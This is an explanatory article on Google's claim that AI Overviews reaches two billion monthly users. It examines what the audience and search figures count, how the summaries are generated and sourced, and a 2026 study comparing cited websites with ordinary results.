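# Google's claim that AI Overviews reaches two billion monthly users

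## What did Google announce, and what is an AI Overview?

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's artificial intelligence writes in reply to a search. Google shows it at or near the top of the ordinary results page, with links to websites on the subject. Google released the feature to the American public in May 2024 and has since extended it to most of the world. In March 2026 Dan Taylor, Google's vice president for global ads, told journalists that AI Overviews had over two billion monthly users. That is about a quarter of the world's population if each user is a separate person.

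### The March 2026 briefing

Taylor was speaking online about search and advertising. The Daily Tribune in the Philippines covered the talk on 13 March in *Google supercharges search and ads*, and Nigerian outlets followed. The fullest report is Akintaro (2026), *Google says AI Overviews has hit 2 billion users globally*, published on 17 March by the business site Nairametrics. Tech Digest, also Nigerian, covered the event more briefly. The Philippine newspaper described a "global media briefing" and the Nigerian outlets a "virtual media roundtable", so Taylor may have given the talk more than once, but the figures agree.

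Taylor sells advertising. According to Google's *Dan Taylor*, a profile for the company's marketing conference, he leads the work of bringing its ad products to market. (A different Dan Taylor writes a trade-press column about search, and the two are easy to confuse.) Across the three accounts, he and Google made these claims:

- AI Overviews has over two billion monthly users, in more than 200 countries and territories and 40 languages.
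- Google handles about five trillion searches a year, and the number is growing, partly because of AI.
- Google Lens, a tool for searching with a photograph or other image, handles over 25 billion searches a month. One in five has "commercial intent", which roughly means that the person may want to buy something.
- People are moving from short keywords to longer, more conversational questions. Queries in AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search page, are typically three times as long as standard ones.
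- People who click through from an AI Overview spend more time on the website they reach.
- Google now places advertisements above, below and within the summaries.
- Google's AI models have cut irrelevant ads by about 40 percent, and the number of AI-generated ad materials tripled in 2025.

The Nigerian reporters also received some local figures, among them that 93 percent of Nigerians use AI to learn about complex topics.

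Little of this was new. TheCable's *'Gen Z drive inquiries' — Google says over 5trn searches recorded yearly* came out of a Google briefing in April 2025. Search Engine Journal reported the two billion users from the company's results that summer, and Google (2026) had raised the figure to more than 2.5 billion by May. Taylor had already held a media roundtable on AI and shopping in October 2025. The headline in the Australian trade site Mumbrella, *Google says AI Overviews drive shopping, some marketers aren't sold*, suggests that some marketers were less enthusiastic on that occasion.

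Taylor described the state of the business as an "expansionary moment" for Search, a phrase the company has used repeatedly. Pichai (2025), the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, had used it with investors the previous October. Srinivasan (2026), in *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, applied it to businesses and consumers generally, and Pichai (2026) repeated it in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The claim is that AI answers lead people to search more. This matters to Google because many observers had expected the reverse. A person who gets a complete answer might have less reason to search again, and a person who likes AI answers might take their questions to a chatbot.

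### The parts of a results page

The parts of a Google results page differ in who wrote the text, whether anyone paid for the placement, and where a click leads.

The oldest part of Google's results page is the list of organic results, the unpaid links that Google's software selects from its index of the web and ranks. In its guide to the page, Google calls the standard kind a text result, "formerly known as a 'web result' or 'plain blue link'". Each one shows the site's name and address, a linked title, and a snippet, which is a few lines about the page. A click on one of these is an organic click, and for most websites it brings a reader for free. Much of the open web has depended on this exchange, in which publishers let Google index their pages and Google sends them visitors.

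Sponsored results are links or product advertisements that businesses pay for. They can look much like organic results, apart from a label. Advertisers compete for the positions in an auction, and Google earns money when people click.

Google has also shown answers of its own for years. A featured snippet shows an extract from a single website above the link to the page, which reverses the usual order, according to Google's help pages. "People also ask" lists related questions, and some of its answers are featured snippets too. Knowledge panels give facts about a person, place or thing from the Knowledge Graph, Google's own database. All of these let a person finish a search without leaving Google. The trade term is a zero-click search, meaning one after which the user opens no outside website from the results page. A rise in such searches is bad for websites, but is not by itself good or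 bad for the people searching, because the term covers both those who found their answer and those who gave up.

Google added the AI Overview to these parts in 2024. It appears in a shaded box. According to TechTarget's *What are Google's AI Overviews (formerly SGE)?*, the main difference from the older featured snippet is that a snippet takes its text from one page, while an AI Overview combines material from several. The trade publication Search Engine Land says it usually draws on four to eight. A reader can find a featured snippet's words on the page it links to, but an AI Overview's sentences are new and may not appear on any page, even when every linked page is relevant.

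On a desktop computer, the overview usually appears above the organic results, according to Search Engine Land, and on a phone it often fills most of the first screen. Schwartz (2026) reported in August, in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, that some overviews were expanding automatically and pushing the ordinary results further down. Taylor had already said in 2025, in Digiday's *How Google is adapting its traditional search ads for AI Mode*, that Google was "far beyond" the days of ten blue links.

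The last part is the way into AI Mode, where AI writes the whole answer and the user can keep asking questions while the system carries over the context. Google began testing AI Mode in March 2025 with paying subscribers who opted in. For a while, the main way to reach it was a tab or button near the search box. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced that users could type a follow-up question directly into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. 9to5Google reported that tapping "Show more" on the results page became another way in.

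The two products have become less distinct since then. Liz Reid, who oversees search at Google, told Michigan Public (2026) that the aim was to bring "the best of web and the best of AI together". In July Pichai described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless Search experience". Dent (2026) reported in *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* that a November redesign of the desktop home page gave Google's AI more prominence again, despite complaints from users and employees. Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* that within days Google had turned the AI Mode button there into a switch between the two interfaces. The products were still fairly distinct when Taylor spoke in March, but someone who hears an audience figure for AI Overviews today has more reason to ask where one product ends and the other begins.

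### How an AI Overview differs from a chatbot

Google uses the name Gemini for both the family of AI models that writes AI Overviews and a chatbot app that competes with ChatGPT. The app reached one billion users in October 2026, according to Pichai in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Google distinguishes AI Overviews from chatbots by how they produce answers. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised Gemini model that works with the systems that rank web pages and is designed to show only information that good web results support. Early chatbots answered from what their models had absorbed in training. The distinction was real in 2023 but is weaker now, since chatbots routinely search the web as well.

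A clearer difference between AI Overviews and chatbots is whether the user chose to use AI. People open the Gemini app or ChatGPT to ask an AI a question, but they can get an AI Overview just by searching Google. According to Google's help page, the summaries appear "when our systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful". Users have had no setting to turn them off. TechRepublic's *What Is Google's AI Overviews?* quotes a support page on which Google compares the summaries to knowledge panels and other fixed features of Search. The article suggests choosing the Web tab at the top of the page to get a plain list of links instead.

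The two billion figure for AI Overviews largely reflects how many people use Google, while the Gemini app's one billion users reflect demand for AI, at least among those who opened the app on purpose.

### From experiment to default

Google introduced the feature in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience, an experiment that people had to sign up for through Search Labs, the company's testing programme. In March 2024 it began showing the summaries to some users who had not signed up, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. In May 2024 it renamed the feature AI Overviews and launched it across the United States.

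Within days of the launch, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. The most famous recommended glue to keep the cheese on a pizza, advice that PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, traces to an old forum post. Another recommended eating rocks, based on the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

Reid published an explanation on 30 May. As PPC Land summarises it, the system had misinterpreted some queries, missed the nuance of some web pages, and run into "data voids", subjects on which the web holds little reliable material. Few serious pages discuss eating rocks, for example, so a joke can easily be the best match. Reid distinguished these errors from hallucination, in which a model makes something up. The explanation seems right for the pizza and the rocks, because the bad advice did exist on the web. It is not very reassuring, though, because a system that picks sources and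 restates them confidently in its own words has to be able to recognise a joke, and here it could not. By March 2025 Google was saying that it had limited the summaries on nonsensical searches and made satire less likely to appear in them.

Reid also said that fewer than one in every seven million unique queries with an AI Overview had produced a violation of Google's content policies. Those policies cover explicit, hateful or dangerous material. A summary can get a date or a name wrong without violating them, so the figure doesn't measure how often the summaries contained errors.

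The errors did not slow the expansion for long. According to PPC Land's chronology, AI Overviews reached Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia in August 2024, more than 100 countries by October, nine European countries in March 2025, and 200 countries and 40 languages by May 2025. Taylor's geographical claim was already ten months old when he made it. It also had a large exception in France, where Google did not switch on AI Overviews until 22 July 2026, four months after the briefing.

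### What outsiders can check

The French case shows that some of Taylor's claims can be checked. Anyone in a country can run searches there to see whether summaries appear, in which languages, and whether there are ads above, below or inside them. Researchers can go further than Taylor did by sampling thousands of searches, comparing the summaries with their sources, or tracking what consenting users click.

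Only Google has the records to count its users and searches, so outsiders can at best estimate the headline numbers from samples. The same is true of the Lens figure and the 40 percent fall in irrelevant ads, which also depend on what Google counts as "commercial" or "irrelevant". None of the three accounts of the briefing defines either term. The claim that search is growing because of AI is even harder to test, because searches could grow for many reasons. To isolate the effect of AI, somebody would have to compare similar people with and without the summaries.

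Website owners can only partly check Taylor's claim about longer visits. They can measure how long visitors stay, but they also need to know which visitors came from an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, the reports Google has offered site owners since June 2026 count how often a page appears in its AI features, but not how often people click. Even if Taylor is right, visits may be longer because people with quick questions now read the summary and don't click. The remaining visitors would be those who wanted to read at length, so the average visit would grow longer while the number of visits fell.

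Google also tends to drop qualifications when it repeats such claims. Rijo (2026) reported an example that autumn in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*. Google's Shivani Mohan had told advertisers that one search in six is multimodal, meaning it uses something besides typed text, such as an image. In May, Google had given that proportion only for AI Mode in the United States.

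## Where do the two figures come from, and what do they count?

Both figures in Taylor's March 2026 briefing described Google Search as it stood around the middle of 2025 or earlier. Google had announced two billion users in July 2025 and five trillion searches a year in March 2025, and it based the search figure on internal data from January 2025. Taylor's statements were still true, because "over two billion" stays true as the audience grows.

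### How the audience figure grew

Google usually updates its audience figure for AI Overviews when it reports quarterly results or at I/O, its annual developer conference. In October 2024, when the feature reached more than 100 countries, Search Engine Journal reported a monthly audience of over one billion. In April 2025, Pichai (2025) told investors that the number was "over 1.5 billion users per month", and Google repeated that figure at I/O in May.

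The two-billion figure dates from 23 July 2025. According to the official transcript, Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai said that AI Overviews had "over 2 billion monthly users" across more than 200 countries and territories and 40 languages. Taylor gave journalists the same three numbers almost eight months later, in nearly the same words.

Two months after the briefing, Pichai (2026) raised the figure to over 2.5 billion in *I/O 2026*. Google is unlikely to have gained half a billion users in those two months. If the audience grew steadily from July 2025 to May 2026, it was already near 2.4 billion when Taylor spoke.

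| Date | Audience of AI Overviews | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | over 1 billion | monthly users |
| April 2025 | over 1.5 billion | users per month |
| July 2025 | over 2 billion | monthly users |
| March 2026 (Taylor) | over 2 billion | monthly users |
| May 2026 | over 2.5 billion | monthly active users |
| June 2026 | over 2.5 billion | monthly users |

The June count comes from EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), which still used it in mid-October. On the July 2026 results call, Pichai gave totals for AI Mode and the Gemini app but none for AI Overviews. After the October results, Rijo (2026) tabulated Alphabet's AI usage figures over five quarters in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The table has a row for the Gemini app's users and one for traffic from software that calls Google's models, but none for AI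 Overviews.

The audience grew by about half a billion in the six months to April 2025, by another half billion in the next three months, and by a third half billion in the ten months after that. Google was adding roughly 80 million users a month in the first period, 170 million in the second and 50 million in the third. These rates are rough, because Google announces round thresholds and the true number could be well above any of them. Still, growth was fastest in the spring of 2025, when Google was switching the feature on in Europe and then in most of the remaining countries, and it slowed once there were few places left to add.

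Rediff's *AI Search Reshapes Google's Future* (2026) reports that Google Search as a whole has more than three billion users. AI Overviews' audience of 2.5 billion is roughly five-sixths of that, so it cannot add many more users unless Search does too.

### Five trillion searches

Google has rarely published its total number of searches. It gave 1.2 trillion for 2012. In 2016 it said only that it handled "trillions" a year, which the trade press read as at least two trillion. In March 2025 it announced more than five trillion, with a footnote to internal data from that January. Taylor's figure a year later, "about five trillion", was the same number.

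Five trillion searches a year is about 13.7 billion a day, or 158,500 a second. Spread over three billion users, that is about 1,670 searches per user a year, or between four and five a day.

The total has certainly grown, but the series has too few points to show when or why. If Google handled two trillion searches in 2016, then reaching five trillion by January 2025 took growth of about 11 percent a year. If the "trillions" of 2016 meant three trillion, the rate was closer to 6 percent. AI Overviews existed for only the last eight months of that period, and was available mostly in the United States for the first few of those months. The rise therefore provides almost no evidence about the effect of AI on searching, although Taylor presented the total and the AI explanation together.

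In October 2026, Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years and credited the company's AI investments, Xinhua reported. This evidence of growth is more recent but does not include a total, and a growth rate cannot be turned into a number of searches without a current base. The base that Taylor used was fourteen months old. At the long-run rates above, the true total in March 2026 would have been around 5.4 to 5.6 trillion.

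Google did not explain what counts as a search when it gave the five trillion figure. Somebody who misspells a name and searches again with the correct spelling types two queries to find one thing, while switching from the ordinary results to the Images tab loads a second page of results without a new query. Programs also send queries to Google automatically, and Google may or may not filter them out. Google's AI systems can also run several related searches before answering a single question, a technique called query fan-out. Including those background searches would greatly inflate the total. Nothing suggests that Google includes them, but the footnote to "internal data" does not rule it out.

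Google's remarks to investors hint at what the five trillion searches a year include. In the July 2025 transcript, Philipp Schindler, the chief business officer, called Google Lens searches one of the fastest-growing "query types on Search", which implies that a photograph of a pair of shoes counts as a search. If so, Lens's 25 billion searches a month would make up about 6 percent of the total. Pichai said in July 2026 that AI Mode was increasing "Search queries overall", so a question put to AI Mode is probably a Search query too.

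If Google counts each follow-up question in AI Mode as a search, the growth rate since 2025 is hard to interpret. Someone planning a weekend in Lisbon in 2023 might have searched once and opened four websites. In AI Mode, they might ask one question and four follow-ups, which Google would record as five searches. PPC Land (2026) reports Google's statement that AI Mode queries more than doubled every quarter in the product's first year. Some of the recent growth in searches could therefore come from people splitting one task into more queries, and a single total cannot separate this from people bringing Google more tasks.

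### What is a monthly user?

A "monthly active user" usually means someone who, at least once in a month, used a product in a way that the company has chosen to count. For a chatbot app, that might be opening the app or sending a message, and the choice makes only a modest difference because few people open a chatbot and leave without typing. For AI Overviews, the choice matters a great deal because the summary appears on a page that people opened for another reason.

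Suppose three people search for the side effects of a medicine and all get a summary. Ana scrolls past it to a hospital's website. Ben reads it and closes the page. Chloe expands it and types a follow-up question. Google has three users if it counts everyone who was shown a summary, but only one if it counts people who tapped or clicked on it. The second count includes only Chloe, the one person who did anything that resembles choosing to use AI, and misses Ben, who relied on the summary more than Ana did. Google cannot observe reading directly, though it could guess from how long the text stayed on the screen.

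Pichai did not say which of these Google counts, either when he announced the two billion in July 2025 or when he announced the 2.5 billion in May 2026. AdExchanger's *Q1*, a trade-press report on the April 2025 results call, said it was unclear exactly what the 1.5 billion meant. JP Morgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked on the call how investors should think about the number and, according to AdExchanger, did not get a clear answer.

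The numbers fit the broader meaning, a count of everyone shown a summary, better than the narrower one, a count of people who clicked on a summary or otherwise engaged with it. Under the narrower meaning, an audience of 2.5 billion would mean that about five in six users of Google Search deliberately interact with a summary every month, including people who search only now and then for a football score or a shop's address. It is much easier to believe that five in six see one. The audience also grew fastest while Google was adding countries, as a count of people shown the feature would. AdExchanger leaned towards the narrower meaning because Pichai had described users of AI Overviews as "interacting with AI in a deep way". That reading is possible, but Pichai may have been describing only the keener users.

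Google's wording does little to clarify what the figures count. In the July 2025 remarks, which Google also posted on its blog, AI Overviews had "monthly users" while AI Mode and the Gemini app had "monthly active users". The difference may have been meant to separate people who see a feature from people who use a product. In May 2026, however, Pichai used "monthly active users" for AI Overviews as well. Either Google had changed what it counted, which would mean the two billion and 2.5 billion figures are not comparable, or it uses the phrases interchangeably. The October 2026 results suggest the second explanation. According to Rijo, Google reported "one billion users" for the Gemini app in its earnings release and more than one billion "monthly active users" in the accompanying presentation, evidently for the same audience.

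The number of users may also differ from the number of people. When people search without signing in, Google has to recognise them by their browser or device. A woman who searches on her phone, a work laptop and a library computer could look like three users. Google can recognise her as one if she signs in everywhere with the same account, but many people have separate accounts for work and home. Google could also undercount, for example when a family shares a computer or tablet. Overcounting seems more likely in most rich countries, where people own several devices. Google may correct for this, but Pichai described no such correction when announcing these figures. If Google's count is otherwise right, two billion users, or a quarter of humanity, is therefore best taken as an upper estimate of the number of people.

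### What the audience figure can and cannot show

A monthly count of people shown a summary is a useful measure of reach. It shows that Google can put a new kind of text in front of a large part of the world's internet users within two years, without requiring them to install anything. *Google's I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt* (Oreskovic and Goldman, 2026) treats the 2.5 billion figure as a sign of how well Google can use its existing products to distribute AI. The count also helps show how many people errors could affect. If the summaries seriously misled one user in a thousand each month, they would mislead 2.5 million people.

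The figure is a poor guide to how much people use the summaries, and some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the share of searches that produce a summary and *n* the number of searches a person makes in a month. If each search has the same independent chance of producing one, the probability that the person sees at least one summary that month is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At the average worked out above, *n* is about 140. If one search in twenty produces a summary, an average searcher sees about 7 summaries a month and has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing at least one. If one search in five does, the searcher sees about 28, but the chance of seeing at least one can hardly rise. Google could therefore quadruple the number of summaries it shows these people, or cut it from 28 back to 7, and the count of monthly users would barely change.

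For a lighter user who searches 20 times a month, the chance of seeing at least one summary rises from 64 to 99 percent as the share of searches that show one goes from one in twenty to one in five. The chance also depends on what a person searches for, which the formula doesn't account for. Someone who only types the names of websites may rarely see a summary. Still, once a feature appears on even a modest share of searches, its monthly audience will approach that of the search engine.

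The growth from two billion to 2.5 billion monthly users does not show that people came to like or trust the summaries, or read them more often, or how many more summaries Google displayed. A better measure of use would be the number of summaries shown per day, combined with the share that people expanded or followed up on.

Use of the Gemini app has grown much faster than its audience. According to Pichai, its monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million between May 2025 and May 2026, while its daily requests grew more than sevenfold. The average monthly user was therefore making about three times as many requests as a year before, an increase that can't be seen from the audience figures alone.

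### AI Mode, the Gemini app and ChatGPT

Set beside other AI products, AI Overviews looks like the largest by a wide margin.

| Product | Reported users | Period | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | over 2.5 billion | month | June 2026 |
| AI Mode | over 1 billion | month | June 2026 |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | month | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | week | September 2026 |

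ChatGPT's figure covers a week and the other three cover a month, which makes ChatGPT look smaller than it is. A monthly audience includes everyone who used the product in any one week of that month, and usually others who used it only in the other weeks. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion, reported by EconoTimes, is therefore a minimum for ChatGPT's monthly audience. That probably puts ChatGPT ahead of the Gemini app, which EconoTimes says passed one billion monthly users in August. It is impossible to say how much of the gap between ChatGPT and AI Overviews would close on a monthly count without knowing how many people use ChatGPT only occasionally.

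Even if the two figures covered the same period, they would count different things, because ChatGPT's users have chosen to open a chatbot, while people get AI Overviews just by searching. The fair comparison for ChatGPT is the Gemini app. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults, and 44 percent said they used ChatGPT while 24 percent said they used Gemini, according to EconoTimes. A survey counts people, whereas company figures may count accounts or devices, but it depends on people remembering and describing their habits correctly.

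Gemini has been catching up with ChatGPT in prompt volume. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement company Comscore that Gemini's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants rose from 17 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 percent. Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked or its margins of error, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

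People initially had to seek out AI Mode, so its early numbers were small. It had 100 million monthly active users in the United States and India in July 2025, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* gives 75 million daily active users for the third quarter of that year. These figures don't show that three-quarters of AI Mode's users came back every day, because they cover different dates and the product was growing quickly. AI Mode expanded worldwide in autumn 2025, and by May 2026 it had passed one billion monthly users.

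The billion for AI Mode also shouldn't be added to the 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, because both products are part of Google Search and many people use both. EconoTimes notes that Google has not disclosed how many. If Search had exactly three billion users, at least half a billion of them would have to use both products, since the two audiences add up to 3.5 billion. This calculation is rough because Google gives all three numbers only as minimums. The real overlap is probably much larger, since someone who uses AI Mode even once a month is likely to run an ordinary search as well, and so to see a summary.

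Google has since made the two audiences even harder to separate by joining the products, first with follow-up questions in May 2026 and then with the switch on the desktop home page in November. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) concluded from the autumn results that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search were becoming one product.

Google announced AI Mode's first billion users on the same day as the new follow-up route, so the merger contributed little or nothing to that figure. It could add considerably to later ones, because a person who asks a follow-up question under a summary may now count as a user of both AI Overviews and AI Mode in the same minute, without having set out to use either. If Google reports a sharp rise in AI Mode's audience in 2027, the shorter path into it may be part of the explanation. If Google starts giving a single number for AI in Search,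 that number will probably be close to the audience of Search itself, which was above three billion before the merger began.

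## How does Google produce an AI Overview and choose its sources?

For each search, Google's software decides whether to show a summary. If so, it finds web pages on the subject, passes material from them to a Gemini model, and displays the model's summary with links. Google has outlined these steps but published few details. This section follows the steps using an example from Google's guide for website owners, the question "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

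### Deciding whether to show a summary

According to Google's March 2025 description of the feature, an AI Overview appears only when it adds something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in its quality. The lawn question probably meets both conditions, since useful advice about weeds is spread across many websites. A search for a garden centre's name probably fails the first, because the person just wants the centre's website. Google also tries not to show summaries on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may leave them out for breaking news.

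Google does not publish the criteria or thresholds behind these rules. It is also unclear whether the software predicts from the query alone if a good summary is possible, or writes one and then checks it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of more than 55,000 searches, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found seven results pages whose code contained a hidden message that no AI Overview was available. This may mean that Google sometimes starts a summary and abandons it, but the message could also be left over from the page's template.

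Google can show an AI Overview when it shouldn't, or withhold one that would have been useful. When people asked about eating rocks in 2024, it showed a summary, though the best response was to show none. Withholding a useful summary does less harm, since the person still has the ordinary search results.

### Query fan-out and retrieval

To answer the lawn question, the software may run searches beyond the one the person typed. In this process, called query fan-out, a model writes several related queries and the system runs them at the same time. Google's examples for the lawn are "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". Nikola Todorovic, an engineer on Google Search, has described the same procedure for AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal. The system splits a complex query into parts, gets results for each, and combines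 them into one answer.

Fan-out helps because a page can answer one part of a question very well and still rank poorly for the whole question. A gardener's article on pulling dandelions by hand might be the best result for "remove weeds without chemicals" but rank low for the original question. Fan-out gives the article a chance of reaching the model.

The extra queries can also make the answer less useful. None of Google's three example queries is about why the lawn has weeds. If the cause is compacted soil or mowing too short, an answer that relies on those searches might recommend a weedkiller without addressing the cause. A question's wording can bias the results too. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", and AI Overviews could easily have the same weakness.

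Google's *AI features and your website* says only that AI Overviews "may use" fan-out. Google's guides do not say how often it does, how many queries a typical summary involves, or how the software weighs the sets of results against each other.

The queries go to Google's index, and the ranking systems that order the ordinary results also pick pages for the model. A page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet from it. The website must also be included in Google's AI features, which site owners control through a setting in Google's Search Console.

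Some of the material in AI Overviews comes from sources other than the linked pages. Google says the model also works with the Knowledge Graph, and Xu and colleagues concluded that temperatures and rain forecasts in the summaries they collected came from Google's weather feeds.

Retrieval fails when the web has little good material on a subject, or when the stored copy of a page is out of date. It can also fail on a well-covered subject, because ranking systems assess a page's relevance and general reliability but do not check each sentence on it.

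### Writing from pages and writing from memory

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model. When it answers from memory, it relies only on these numbers, so it cannot look up the page where a fact appeared and has no information about events after its training ended. It usually gets facts right if they appeared thousands of times in the training text, but for rare facts it often produces something that only sounds right.

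Google produces AI Overviews using retrieval-augmented generation, also called grounding. The software puts retrieved text in the model's input along with the question, so the model can paraphrase that text instead of relying on what it learned in training. The answer can then cover an obscure company or news from the previous day, and readers can compare it with the source pages.

In *Google's AI Mode model knows little on its own*, the search-marketing firm DEJAN reports asking Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a recent Google model, about DEJAN. Without search results or the firm's home page, the model guessed the firm's business from its web address and named none of its products. With either source, it described the firm correctly. DEJAN tested only its own name, so the result doesn't give a general error rate, but models' recall of small firms tends to be poor.

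Grounding makes the model less likely to invent information but doesn't prevent it. The model still writes every sentence, and its training influences what it writes. It can fill a gap in the source pages with unreliable information from its training, or leave out a condition that made a piece of advice safe.

An AI Overview can also combine true statements into bad advice. Suppose one page recommends applying a herbicide in early spring to stop weed seeds from sprouting, and another recommends sowing grass on bare patches in early spring. Each page may be right, but a reader who followed both recommendations would waste the grass seed, because that kind of herbicide generally stops grass from sprouting too.

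Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other AI products might, but concedes that they can misinterpret web pages or miss context. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine.

### Which Gemini model writes the summaries?

More than one model probably writes AI Overviews. According to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*, Google began sending the most difficult questions to Gemini 3 in November 2025 through a router, software that sorts questions and passes them to different models. In January 2026, Google announced in *Just ask anything* that Gemini 3 was becoming the default for AI Overviews worldwide.

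Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the newest model with a confirmed role. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that Google made it the default in AI Mode on 12 November 2026 and uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. That wording implies that a different model handles easier questions, presumably including the one about the lawn. That model may still be Gemini 3, or Google may have replaced Gemini 3 since January.

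AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models, so an upgrade to one does not necessarily change the other. News reports often obscure this distinction by saying that a new model now powers "Search". For example, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) reported that when Google adopted Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, it announced the model as the default for AI Mode.

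Google customises Gemini 4 Hydrogen for AI Overviews, so tests of the public version may not match what searchers get. Google evidently chose Hydrogen partly for its speed. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, cites TechCrunch for Google's claim that the model finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as its previous fast model, and adds that Google reported no accuracy figures.

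The change of model may also affect which websites people see. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reported that Robby Stein, a vice president for Google Search, said Hydrogen improves fan-out and leads to "a broader range of helpful links than before".

### Attaching links and placing the summary

Google says the links in an AI Overview lead to pages that support the information in it. It also says its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", so some links may lead to pages that the software found to match a sentence it was already writing. Such a link is useful because it shows that another website supports the sentence. It does not show where the sentence came from, though readers may take it for a footnote that does. Google does not say how many links are chosen this way.

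Some links include a few words from the cited page so that a browser can jump to the passage where they appear. This makes a claim easier to check if it is the right passage. The software can also cite a page that covers the subject but doesn't contain the claim, and a reader will only discover this by opening the page.

Finally, Google places the summary on the results page and hides the end of long ones behind a "Show more" button. Xu and colleagues had to program their software to click it to collect the full text. If the advice about the lawn ends with a warning to keep pets off treated grass, a person who reads only the visible part will miss it.

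### The study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery

Outsiders cannot see how Google chooses its sources, but they can compare the links in an AI Overview with the other links on the same results page. Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis did this on a large scale in spring 2026.

Every day, their program collected the searches trending in the United States, in 19 categories, from Google Trends. It then searched Google for each one in a fresh Chrome browser with no search history. Between 13 March and 21 April it ran 55,393 searches, of which 7,583 (13.7 percent) produced an AI Overview. For each of these, the program saved the summary, its links, and every other link on the first results page. It also saved the text of the cited pages, except those on social platforms.

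The fresh browser prevented one search from influencing the next, but the results may not match what a signed-in user with years of history sees. All the searches came from a data centre in Northern Virginia, so the study covers only the American version of the feature.

The choice of trending searches matters more, because it means American sport and celebrity news heavily influence the overall averages. Sport made up 51 percent of the searches and health only 0.5 percent, or 278 searches. Sport and entertainment together produced just over half of the summaries. About half of the searches were for queries that trended on more than one day. A question that people ask steadily, such as how to get rid of weeds, might never enter the sample.

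### Which websites do the summaries cite?

The summaries in the study had between 1 and 32 links, with a median of 8. The median was 12 for travel summaries, 11 for health and 7 for sport.

The citations were spread over 7,479 websites. The most cited were YouTube, with 5.5 percent of the links, and the English Wikipedia, with 4.4 percent, followed by Facebook, Instagram and *USA Today*. These five received 20 percent of the citations. On the rest of the results page, 47 percent of the links went to the five most common websites, so AI Overviews distributed their links more widely.

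On average, 29.8 percent of the websites cited in a summary appeared nowhere else on the first page of results. Only 31.5 percent appeared among the top five links. Xu and colleagues counted websites rather than individual pages, so a website counted as a match even if the summary and the results linked to different pages on it. The overlap in pages may therefore be smaller.

Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for AI Overviews by a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. The overlap figures alone do not establish this. Fan-out would produce the same pattern even if Google used the same ranking algorithm for both, because the system would be ranking pages for different queries. The article on pulling dandelions by hand could rank first for one of the extra queries and still be missing from the results page the person sees. Researchers could test this by running likely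 fan-out queries and checking whether the missing websites rank well for them.

Google says that "top web results" back up the summaries. This may be true if it includes top results for the fan-out queries, which the person never typed. Either way, someone who looks for the sources among the ordinary results below the summary will often not find them.

The missing websites scored slightly higher on the study's measure of credibility than the cited websites that did appear on the page, and far fewer of their links led to social media.

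AI Overviews and the first page differed most clearly in how often they linked to user-generated content, which the study defined as anything on platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms supplied 14.2 percent of the links in AI Overviews and 49.9 percent of the links on the first page. The study did not count Wikipedia as user-generated content because its volunteers enforce editorial rules.

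The gap appeared in every category. In science, user-generated content made up 15 percent of citations, compared with 56 percent of first-page links. In health, the figures were 11 percent and 27 percent. Less than 1 percent of citations were to Reddit. The smaller share of user-generated content is only a rough sign of better sources, because it counts both a hospital's YouTube channel and a stranger's video about miracle cures.

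### Are the cited sources more credible?

Xu and colleagues compared credibility using PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news websites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The score applies to a whole website, so it cannot show whether a particular page is right or whether the summary repeats it correctly. Many websites have no score, so PC1 covered only 60 percent of the links in the summaries and 49 percent of those on the first page.

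Links with a score averaged 0.732 in AI Overviews and 0.611 on the first page. The difference is nearly as large as the one between Reuters and the *New York Times*. But the first pages in the study contained about 32 links each, and few people look at that many. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison search by search, using only the links nearest the top.

| First-page links included | Average score of cited sources | Average score of first-page links |
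|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Top 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

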